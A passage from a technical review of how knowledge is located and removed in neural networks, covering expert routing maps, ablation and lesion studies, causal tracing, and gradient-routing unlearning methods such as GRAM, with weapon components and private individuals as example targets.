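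The task makes little difference to routing either. *MoTE* (2025) reports that routing in a small vision-language model stayed largely the same from one task to another, while image and text tokens took clearly different routes. In a model with 256 experts per layer, *MoEMB* (2026) found that photographs and videos used much the same experts, while document pages and text used different ones. That analysis used only 16 examples of each kind of data. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that a model used the same vision experts to describe pictures as to generate them.

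Image patches show some division by subject. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* compared the internal vectors of image patches from twelve datasets, including medical images, flowers and diagrams. A patch's nearest neighbours were more likely to share its dataset than its average colour or its position in the picture. Position seems to matter less here than in the early layers of the 2021 model, although the comparison covered the routers' inputs, not where the routers sent the patches.

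The same study introduced a way to label experts without using images. Each expert has its own row in the router's matrix, and the researchers found the ten words in the model's vocabulary that best matched that row. If at least nine related to medicine, for example, they labelled the expert medical. In one layer they examined closely, the router sent images disproportionately to the experts labelled for the images' subject.

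This could help a developer search for weapons experts without collecting photographs of weapons. But the labels are noisy because another model judges which words belong to a subject, and it sometimes counted fragments such as "ness" as medical. The groups are also very large. The method labelled 1,103 of Qwen3-VL's 6,144 experts medical and 2,768 mathematical.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists* examined routing for individual kinds of object, using 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each class, it listed the experts that at least 60% of the images used on several patches, then measured how much the lists overlapped between each pair of classes. Classes with closer meanings tended to share more experts, but the correlation between distance in meaning and overlap was only −0.38, so distance in meaning accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap (0.38 squared).

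Some related classes had very similar routes, including pairs that look quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs. Tabby cats and golden retrievers also used similar experts. This supports the idea that routing follows meaning as well as appearance.

However, text about a subject may not reveal which experts process pictures of it. *Seeing but Not Thinking* gave Qwen3-VL mathematics problems both as text and as images of that text, and the model used different experts for each. Experts that favoured images were concentrated in the early and final layers, while those that favoured mathematics were mostly in the middle.

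In another experiment, the model saw a picture of a digit, such as 3, followed by typed text such as "+ 2 =". The researchers took the internal vectors for two typed digits, subtracted the vector for the pictured digit from the image tokens, and added the vector for the other digit. In the middle layers, this changed the answer to fit the new digit more than 90% of the time. The model had represented the digit in much the same way whether it came from a picture or from text. Routing did not show this similarity, since pictures and text tend to use different experts.

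### From a shared route to stored knowledge

Routing maps provide good evidence of shared routes for broad groups such as animals or medical images, and weaker evidence for single classes. A weapon component is a narrower target than any of these. ImageNet has classes for rifles and revolvers but none for their parts, and an expert that favours artificial, geometric objects would receive firing pins along with other pins, bolts and brackets. Judging from these studies, a route specific to one person seems even less likely. If a new crop or colour balance can change the route of a single photograph, pictures of someone taken years apart are unlikely to share a route that other people's pictures don't use.

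Even a perfectly consistent route would not show where the model stores its knowledge. Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested where knowledge is stored more directly by training probes on each expert's output to distinguish pairs of the ten STL10 classes. The probes could tell animals from vehicles using any expert's output and, less accurately, one kind of animal or vehicle from another. The experts were very similar in which classes their outputs could separate, although they received different images and responded most strongly to different things. The result held on THINGS, where the probes had to distinguish 27 broader categories.

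So the experts that rarely receive a category may still contain enough information to recognise it, in which case deleting the experts on the category's usual route would leave that information in place. This may be partly because every expert reads the output of the same three shared blocks, which may already have largely separated the classes. Qwen3-VL hardly needed its image-only experts despite using them heavily, which is another reason to doubt that deleting the most-used experts would remove the knowledge.

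A map can still save a developer work, mainly by ruling experts out. The developer can compare how the model routes photographs of weapon components and photographs of similar harmless parts, taken from many angles and against many backgrounds. If both sets go to the same experts, there is little reason to expect that deleting those experts would stop the model from recognizing weapon components without also affecting how it recognizes the harmless parts. If the routes differ, the developer can use the map to choose which experts to switch off and test.

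## What is lost when experts or category-selective units are switched off

A routing map can show that one expert receives most pictures of weapon components, but the model's performance may not depend on what that expert does with them. Ablation tests this directly by switching the expert off and measuring which abilities get worse. Routing and ablation results can differ sharply. Qwen3-VL, for example, used its image-only experts heavily, but switching them off had little effect on its performance.

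The result also depends on how the researcher switches the expert off. In the earlier example of a four-expert layer, deleting expert 2 let expert 4 take its place, and the evidence for a weapon part fell from 7.8 to 3.1. If the researcher instead leaves the router alone and sets expert 2's output to zero, expert 2 keeps its weight of 0.73 and no other expert replaces it, so the evidence falls to 0.27 × 2, or about 0.5. Zeroing measures how much the model was relying on an expert, but it can overstate how much the model would lose if the router could choose a replacement.

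### Zeroing one expert at a time

Oldfield and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, tested whether single experts come to specialize in single image classes by zeroing experts. They expected such specialization to require a very large number of experts, which normally means a very large number of weights. An ordinary layer with N experts, each turning I input numbers into O output numbers, needs N × I × O weights. Their design builds every expert's weight matrix by mixing R simple patterns that all the experts share. Each expert has only R mixing weights of its own, and the layer needs R(N + I + O) numbers plus the router.

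The router gives each expert a coefficient instead of selecting the top k. The coefficients add up to 1, and a coefficient can be exactly zero. The researchers did not need a load-balancing penalty, so the design avoids the limit that balancing places on experts for rare categories.

They added such layers to two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO (which learned from images without labels), and fine-tuned the result on ImageNet. Then they set one expert's weight matrix to zero, measured accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes, restored the expert and moved on to the next. If y_c is the accuracy on class c before the ablation and ŷ_c the accuracy after it, the share of that class's accuracy lost is

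d_c = (y_c − ŷ_c)/y_c.

A value of 0 means that the class lost nothing, and 1 means that it lost everything. A perfect specialist would have a 1 for one class and a 0 for the other 999, a pattern called a one-hot vector. The polysemanticity score measures how far an expert is from that ideal:

p = ||d − 1||₂.

Here d is the list of all the losses, and the bold **1** is the one-hot vector with its 1 at the class that lost most. The score p is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries, and a lower p means greater specialisation.

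Take a model with three classes, rifle, revolver and teapot, and accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.60 before any ablation.

| Expert zeroed | Accuracy afterwards | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.81, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.10, 0 | √(0.25² + 0.10² + 0²) ≈ 0.27 |
| B | 0.64, 0.72, 0.48 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | √(0.80² + 0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.85 |
| C | 0.76, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.05, 0, 0 | √(0.95² + 0² + 0²) = 0.95 |

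Expert A is close to a rifle specialist, while expert B helps with everything. Expert C affects only rifles but has the highest p because the model hardly needs it. An expert therefore gets a low p only if it serves one class and is hard to replace, and a developer would want both to be true before deleting it. A high p can mean either that the expert is broadly useful or that it is redundant.

The average p, which excludes experts whose removal changed no class's accuracy, fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. This happened with both CLIP and DINO, and whether the new layer was last or next to last in the network. The fall is consistent with dividing the classes among more experts, since each expert must cover about 31 classes when there are 32 experts and about one when there are 1,024. It is good evidence that recognition of a single class can come to depend heavily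 on a single expert.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that deleting the expert would remove the knowledge. The new layer sits at the end of the model, after CLIP or DINO has extracted the image's features. Zeroing an expert there breaks the link between those features and the class, and anyone with labelled photographs could train a new link. ImageNet's classes are also about equally common, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a category as rare as weapon components.

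The shared patterns would make recovery even easier. Zeroing an expert's matrix in this design means setting its R mixing weights to zero, while every other expert continues to use the patterns. In one of the paper's models, each expert's matrix has about 30,700 entries but only 512 mixing weights. To restore the expert, someone would have to relearn those 512 weights, plus its row in the router if the developer had deleted that too. Oldfield and colleagues did not test recovery.

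### Correcting a bias by routing

The model with 512 mixing weights per expert comes from the paper's practical demonstration, which uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as blond hair. Few of the photographs show blond men, and classifiers trained on CelebA often fail to label these men as blond. A CLIP model with a final layer of 128 experts labeled only 40.9% of them correctly.

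Oldfield and colleagues averaged the router's coefficients over the training pictures of blond men to get a typical routing profile. For each new picture, they took the dot product of its coefficients with this profile, scaled it and added it to the picture's score for blond hair, so pictures whose routing matched the profile more closely got a bigger boost. Without any retraining, accuracy on blond men rose from 40.9% to 84.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. An existing method that adjusts the decision threshold did about as well on blond men (84.3%) but left overall accuracy at 92.4%. A similar edit for older women, whose age the model tended to get wrong, raised their accuracy from 55.5% to 86.6%, but overall accuracy fell further, from 89.0% to 84.7%.

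The edit corrected a bias and removed nothing. Every expert kept its weights, and the model gained a correct answer. The result does support the claim of a shared route, because the routing for blond men was distinctive enough to use for steering the model. A developer could reverse the sign of the added term to lower the score for "weapon component", but anyone with the weights could undo that by deleting the term.

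### Finer experts in language models

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses many more experts, with 262,144 in each layer of a language model, and includes them from the start of pretraining. It reports that different experts hold mutually exclusive knowledge, and that intervening on chosen experts changes what the model knows about a domain or a language.

Domains and languages are far broader targets than one kind of machined part, so this is encouraging mainly as a sign that very fine division is workable. *Monet* also has the drawback of the multilinear design. Its total number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts, so four times as many experts need only about twice the parameters. This is possible only if its 262,144 experts share weights. Switching off one expert therefore blocks a particular combination of weights, but most of those weights remain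 in use in other experts.

A developer might switch off something smaller than an expert, such as the single-concept neurons that *The Expert Strikes Back* found with probes. But a probe can find a neuron that carries information the model never uses, so the developer would have to switch those neurons off to learn whether the model's answers depend on them.

Researchers can also do the reverse ablation, keeping the experts for one domain and switching off all the rest. Wang, Bhagia and Min report in *EMO* that this severely harms ordinary mixture-of-experts language models even on the domain whose experts remain. Those experts evidently depend on the others. Some of what the others contribute is probably general, such as handling grammar, but some could be knowledge of the domain itself, which would survive if a developer deleted only the domain's own experts.

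### Lesions in networks without experts

Dense vision networks have no experts to delete, so researchers find the weights or units that matter to a category and switch those off, which neuroscientists call a lesion. The damage is often surprisingly selective, given that all categories share the network's parameters.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, switched off individual weights in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After freezing the weights, they trained masks that turn each weight on or off, with the aim of keeping the network accurate with as few weights as possible. They trained one mask on all ten classes as a control and ten others on nine classes each, so that weights needed only for the missing class would tend to be removed. They kept the output layer as it was in the control so that the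 network could still predict the missing class.

In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other nine classes dropped only slightly.

The errors show which features the removed class shared with other classes. Without the airplane weights, the network called airplanes birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against blue backgrounds. Removing the weights that only cats needed made the network better at recognising dogs, and vice versa. A network without the weights exclusive to a weapon component might likewise label it a tool or a plumbing part, which suggests that the features it shares with those objects would remain.

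The experiment favoured separation because a network with only ten classes has capacity to spare. Csordás and colleagues say their findings assume enough capacity for the data, and they found that networks too small for their task share more weights. The result also depended on training, since dropout, which disables random units during training, made the loss on a removed class roughly 30–40% larger.

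The masks may also have singled out weights that affect which answer the network gives, rather than weights that store knowledge. When a mask is trained on nine of ten classes, the tenth is never the right answer, so any weight that pushes the network towards it can only cause mistakes. Training therefore favours switching off those weights, even if the features for recognising the class lie elsewhere.

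In another experiment from the same study, the researchers trained a network to add two separate pairs of numbers and used masks to find the weights it needed for each pair. They then switched off the hidden-layer weights for one pair. The network got just 7% of that pair's sums right when its input and output layers contained only the weights that the control mask had kept, but around 90% when those layers were left whole. The network apparently contained several sub-networks able to do the sums, and the first test didn't reveal them because it had also cut their connections. A developer who saw only the 7% result might have concluded that the ability was gone.

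In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle switched off whole units. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet without labels. Using a method borrowed from brain imaging, they showed the network faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and identified the units that responded significantly more to one of these than to every other kind of picture. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on the network's final features. The classifier's top five guesses included the right class 61.5% of the time.

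They then set all the face-selective units to zero, across seven stages of the network, and repeated this for the other three kinds of selective unit. Zeroing the face units lowered top-five accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten ImageNet classes that depended most on them, while zeroing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the loss on another, so the gap is not an artefact of picking the worst cases. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units did not produce this pattern.

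In the lesion study, it was also true that the more strongly a class had activated a set of units, the more accuracy it tended to lose when those units were switched off, with an average correlation of −0.57. Maps of activity would therefore help a developer choose which units to test, though activity accounts for only about a third of the variation in damage (0.57 squared).

The face lesion caused considerable collateral loss. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the classes with the largest losses included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, which people often appear in or beside. A developer who deleted these units to stop a model from recognising people would also make it worse at recognising dogs. Prince and colleagues did not retrain the damaged network, so the experiment can't show how quickly the lost abilities would return with retraining.

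Removing knowledge of a private person would require a still smaller target. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to identify both individual faces and kinds of object. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, and damaging the parts most important to one task harmed that task more than the other. Networks trained only on objects were poor at telling faces apart. So a developer might be able to remove face identification as a whole while sparing much of object recognition. But removing one person while leaving everyone else recognisable would require separating faces from one another, which a division between faces and objects does not do.

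A result like Prince's, in which one lesion harms an ability and another spares it, can still mislead. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites evidence that single-lesion experiments can be insufficient or biased as proof of cause, even when two lesions have opposite effects. One reason is that two experts may have the same ability. If either can identify a firing pin, switching off one at a time does no harm, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would catch this, but a layer of 128 experts has 8,128 pairs, and the backup may be in another layer.

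### Whether damage reveals where knowledge lies

Even if switching off an expert causes a large and selective loss, the expert may not store the lost knowledge. It might only pass on information that earlier layers computed, or clean up a signal that later layers need. Switching it off would ruin the answer in either case.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the related assumption that the best place to change a fact in a language model is where the model stores it. To locate facts, they used causal tracing. After the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the building's name cut this to 0.001. The researchers then copied internal vectors from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability returned. Layers whose vectors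 restored it appear to carry the fact.

They compared these results with attempts to overwrite 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Their main editing method, ROME, alters the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

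The pattern held when Hase and colleagues tried to erase facts by making the right answer less likely. Across five versions of the editing task and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in success. The pattern also held when they located facts by setting internal vectors to zero, which is close to ablation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others, so many layers could hold a fact even though only some do.

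This weakens a common argument for localisation. Researchers often alter a supposed store of knowledge, see the behaviour change and conclude that the knowledge was stored there. If altering many other places would have changed the behaviour too, the change is weak evidence for that conclusion. Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question from where to edit, and they don't conclude that it is wrong about where information sits. They also note that they used short factual prompts and fairly small language models, so the finding may not carry over to other kinds of knowledge, and recognising objects is a very different kind.

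A more important limit for removal is that the study scored edits by the model's answers. An edit in one layer can change the answer by suppressing a fact stored in another, and someone may still be able to recover the original fact. Where a developer makes the edit could therefore matter a great deal for removal even if it hardly matters for changing the answer.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) builds on that possibility. It separates the parts of a language model that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it to form an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output can pick out the extraction parts, but erasing those may fail when someone asks for the fact in another way. For facts about sports, the researchers trained probes on successive layers to find where the correct sport became readable, then targeted the feed-forward layers that supplied it. The equivalent in a vision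 model would be to find where "weapon component" first becomes readable and ablate the layers there, even if ablating a later expert does more damage to the answer.

Testing any of these methods properly requires knowing where the knowledge is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because agreement between them doesn't prove either is right. They therefore chose the location in advance. They took 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing collection of invented personal details such as phone numbers and birth cities, and split them into six groups. While training language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could update all the weights. Three groups then formed the forget set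 and the other three formed the retain set.

Leading unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks recovered the details. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the true location of the details, it erased them thoroughly and withstood the attacks much better. This fits the results of Hase and colleagues: a developer can change an answer by editing weights in many different places, but a lasting change seems to require editing the weights that hold the knowledge.

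Knowledge of a phone number is easier to remove than knowledge of a weapon component, because no other knowledge in the model depends on the number, whereas the component contains springs and tubes that also appear in harmless objects. In an ordinary vision model, nobody has chosen where the knowledge is stored, so a developer who ablates an expert has no known location to check the result against. This is a strong reason to choose where hazardous knowledge will be stored during training, instead of searching for it afterwards.

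## Experiments that assign knowledge to a removable part during training

Gradient routing lets developers choose, before training, where a model will store hazardous knowledge. Selected training data update only selected parameters, so that what the model learns from those data collects in a part the developers can later delete. Researchers have tested it mostly on language models, with a few small experiments on images.

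### Masking gradients

In ordinary training, after a network processes an example, the training software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how changing that parameter would change the error. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on the example's label, where a 1 lets an update through and a 0 blocks it.

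Suppose a picture of a firing pin gives a gradient of 0.4 for parameter a, in the general part of a network, and 0.2 for parameter b, in the removable part. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training lowers a by 0.04 and b by 0.02. If a mask multiplies the gradient by 0 for a and by 1 for b, a doesn't change and b still falls by 0.02. The mask affects only these updates, and both parameters still contribute to the network's output, so the removable part can build on general features instead of learning them from scratch.

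The full procedure for removing knowledge, which Cloud and colleagues call Expand, Route, Ablate, has five steps once the labelling is included:

1. Label the forget-set examples.
2. Add spare neurons to some of the network's layers.
3. Train the network from scratch on all the data, using masks to steer updates from forget-set examples into the spare neurons.
4. Delete the spare neurons.
5. Train briefly on retain-set examples to repair the damage.

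### Splitting digits and photographs

Their first experiment, which involved no deletion, trained an autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a short code (here 32 numbers) and then redraws the image from that code. Masks let images of the digits 0–4 train the network only through the first 16 numbers, and images of 5–9 only through the last 16.

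To check the split, Cloud and colleagues trained a new decoder to redraw all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It redrew 5–9 well, but for 0–4 it produced almost the same image every time. The table compares this result with results from other ways of training the network. The errors are averages per pixel, and the penalties are extra training terms that mainly push the code's numbers towards zero.

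| How the network was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate decoder for each half | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Only on digits 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only on digits 5–9, with a penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to removing visual knowledge. That network was never trained on a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, yet its code held enough information to redraw them as accurately as the digits it had trained on. Digits share strokes and loops, so a code for some of them works for the rest. Routing produced a clean split only when a penalty discouraged the network from recording unnecessary details. Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" and report less striking results in other settings, though they did split the code into ten parts, one per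 digit.

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a 34-layer image classifier. Images from half the classes trained the network through one half of its final features, and images from the remaining classes trained it through the other half. The two groups separated clearly, but overall accuracy fell significantly, and brief checks suggested that routing caused the fall. The layers before the split had learned from all 100 classes, and deleting half of the final features would leave those layers in place.

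### Deleting the spare neurons

For the unlearning test, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 28 million parameters on short children's stories. They then tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers. The routing was strongest for words such as "tree", which appeared only in those stories, and almost absent for words such as "the".

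For the most strongly routed words, the mask on the original neurons was −0.75, which pushed those neurons away from predicting the word. The method therefore included a mild form of gradient ascent. Preliminary measurements suggested that gradient ascent did not explain the results better than localisation did, since the model also became worse at words in the forget stories that the researchers had not routed.

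The main comparison was with data filtering, meaning here training a new model without the labelled forget stories. When every forget story had a label, filtering was the most robust method against retraining on 64 of them. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for its general loss of quality. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering before and after retraining. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that, with half the labels, gradient routing raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on forget stories by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering. However, the model became worse at everything else as the researchers routed more data.

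In a larger test, researchers routed 20 virology-related words such as "RNA" and "vaccine" into 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by only 1.69 on virology, so the immediate damage was not specific to virology. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two documents. The loss stayed 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The lasting damage was therefore greater on virology, but an attack with two documents is a weak test of whether the knowledge can be recovered.

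### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed where the mask acts. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, calculates every gradient normally and then sets those for the general parameters to zero. The original method blocks gradients as they pass back through a neuron's output, which also alters the gradients reaching other parameters. It does not protect the weights that carry the neuron's output onward, so these can still learn from forget-set examples.

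It also trains the general part of the network to work alone, as it must after the removable parameters are deleted. Those parameters are set to zero while the network processes examples with a retain label. Unlabelled examples train the whole network as usual.

The main experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two filtered models. One was trained without articles labelled as biology, and the other also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also learned more slowly, equivalent to a compute penalty of 5–6%.

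Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps for a model unlearned with RMU, 325 for the model filtered only for biology, and 350 for both the masked model and the strictly filtered one. The masked model's general weakness may explain part of its resistance to retraining. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early enough to be equally weak, its recovery eventually matched that of the one filtered only for biology.

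This result comes close to removal, because recovering the knowledge took about as much training as teaching biology to a model trained without the labelled articles. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training data.

### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several removable abilities at once. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each feed-forward layer has a large core module that always runs and a small auxiliary module for each hazardous domain. The layer's output is

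h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where Eᵢ is a module and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. This resembles the formula for a mixture of experts, but GRAM has no learned router. Data labels decide which modules run during training, and the developer decides afterwards. It therefore needs no load balancing, so a developer can reserve a module for a rare subject.

For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both run, and training always updates the module. It also updates the shared parameters, which include the core and the attention layers, with a set probability (0.5 in the main experiment). A higher probability makes the full model more capable but lets more virology knowledge into the part that can't be deleted. For general text, a randomly chosen module sometimes runs alongside the core, to train the core to work with modules on or off.

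Roland and colleagues measure knowledge with a compute ratio. They first record how the loss of an ordinary model falls during training on all the data. If s(ℓ) is the training step at which that loss reached ℓ, then

compute ratio = s(loss of the modified model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a virology loss of 2.3 at step 4,000 and 2.0 at the end. A modified model with a virology loss of 2.3 has a compute ratio of 0.4, because the ordinary model reached that loss 40% of the way through training. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for retained subjects and 0 for removed ones.

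The main run trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of general text and code. Another four domains (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) each supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private codebase. With its modules switched on or off, the single GRAM model closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data across general, retained and removed subjects, using a fifth of their total training compute.

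To test whether removed knowledge could be recovered, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from a removed domain, about 1.3% of the domain's original training text. They allowed up to 200 passes through this sample and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, but fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

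A smaller experiment on children's stories, with story topics in place of hazardous domains and a shorter attack, gives a sense of the sizes involved:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models reached 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because most of what helps predict one children's story also helps predict another. A model that matches a filtered model can therefore still have a lot of ability on the removed topic.

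The gap between retained and removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, while larger ones gain more from domain-specific knowledge that general text can't supply. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, except on retained virology at 5 billion parameters, where GRAM did unexpectedly well. Roland and colleagues attribute this to their training settings. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once.

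A simpler method trains a model only on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each domain. Adapters did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were present. GRAM did better when several domains were switched on together, and much better when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, GRAM's compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

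The first limitation Roland and colleagues list is entangled capabilities, meaning that wanted and unwanted abilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Their attacker was not very determined, and they expect that much more data or computation would partly restore the removed knowledge, even in filtered models.

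*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters. The updates go into adapters on a frozen, already trained model, so deleting an adapter can remove only what the later training added, and any weapons knowledge in the frozen model would remain.

### Absorption and imperfect labels

A method that trains on hazardous data can remove more hazardous knowledge than one that discards the data. The proposed explanation is absorption. Once labelled examples have taught the removable part some useful features, those features also become active on similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so the general part has less to learn from them. Filtering has no such mechanism, and a model learns from every hazardous example that the filter misses.

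Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set. They switched off all masking and measured how strongly each test example would update each part of the network. Spanish examples would mostly update the removable part, and English examples the rest.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the general part. In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues still consider absorption a possible explanation for GRAM's advantage and say it needs direct investigation.

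Absorption works only if the removable part runs on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, in which forget and retain examples use entirely separate experts. It failed as soon as some labels were missing, because the retain expert processed the unlabelled forget stories and learned from them. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* notes that the removable part also needs enough capacity, or the model will have to store some of the knowledge elsewhere. A commenter on that essay suggested that gradients flowing back through the removable part could also teach the knowledge to earlier layers.

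Absorption could also draw in knowledge that the developer wants to keep. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number inside a language model, that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Florida. This spread to related concepts is useful if a developer has labelled only some weapon components. But a weapons module might absorb knowledge of hydraulic fittings and machine tools in the same way, and deleting the module would then make the model worse at recognising them.

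### Image models built for deletion

Some image models store classes in separable pieces without using gradient routing. *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (Shah, Träuble and colleagues, 2023) used a discrete key-value bottleneck, a large lookup table placed after a frozen image encoder. The encoder turns a picture into a vector, and 256 fixed projections each produce a shorter vector from it. Each shorter vector selects the nearest of 4,096 stored vectors, called keys. Every key has a value, and the average of the selected values gives the prediction.

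Training on a picture changes only the values that the picture selects, so pictures that the encoder represents differently mostly update different values. The lookup acts as an untrained router that chooses among about a million tiny experts. To remove a class, the developer runs its pictures through the model, records which keys they select and blocks the ones selected most often. Later pictures of the class then select other keys, whose values contain little information about it.

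With CLIP as the encoder, Shah and colleagues blocked about 180,000 keys, about 17% of the total, to remove one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Accuracy on that class fell from 96.5% to 0%, while accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 92.6% to 92.9%. They had similar success removing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one of 100 celebrities. In the celebrity experiment, accuracy on the other 99 fell by less than 0.2% of its original value. None of these removals required retraining.

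The celebrity result amounts to suppression, although it looks like the private person's case. The encoder stays frozen throughout, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it may retain information about the removed class. Someone with the weights could ignore the lookup table and train a new classifier on the encoder's features.

Hendrix, Carnemolla and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Forgettable Models*, gave each class its own prompt, a small learned vector that the model receives alongside the picture. Training rewarded the right answer when the correct prompt was present and an even spread of guesses when it was missing. Deleting a prompt removes its class. On blood-cell images in eight categories, accuracy after deletion was 10.5% on the deleted category, slightly below chance, and 97.6% on the others.

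After a prompt is deleted, the model still contains adapters and a final classifier that learned from every class. As a security test, Hendrix and colleagues removed the adapters and kept all the prompts, and accuracy on blood cells fell to 11.7%. They conclude that a stolen prompt is useless on its own. But the result also shows that recognition depends heavily on the adapters. An attacker could keep them and train a replacement prompt. Neither this test nor their test for traces of individual training images covered that attack.

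*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design that shares much less. It divides CIFAR-10's ten classes between separate networks and uses a gating network to send each picture to the right one. Removing a class means retraining only the network that saw it, because the others never learned from that class. But each network has to learn visual features from a fraction of the data, and accuracy was only about 73% with two networks of five classes each. Shah and colleagues reached about 93% on CIFAR-10 by starting from CLIP, but CLIP's shared features make a removed class easy to recover.

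### Weapon parts and individual people

Gradient routing suits weapon components better than it suits individuals, because a developer can decide before training that weapon components are hazardous. Some labels can be missing, but it matters which ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* contrasts the random labelling errors of earlier work with systematic blind spots. An automatic labeller would probably catch a photograph of a complete rifle but miss an unmarked metal part on a workbench. The missed pictures would then be the ones that teach the ability the developer most wants to remove.

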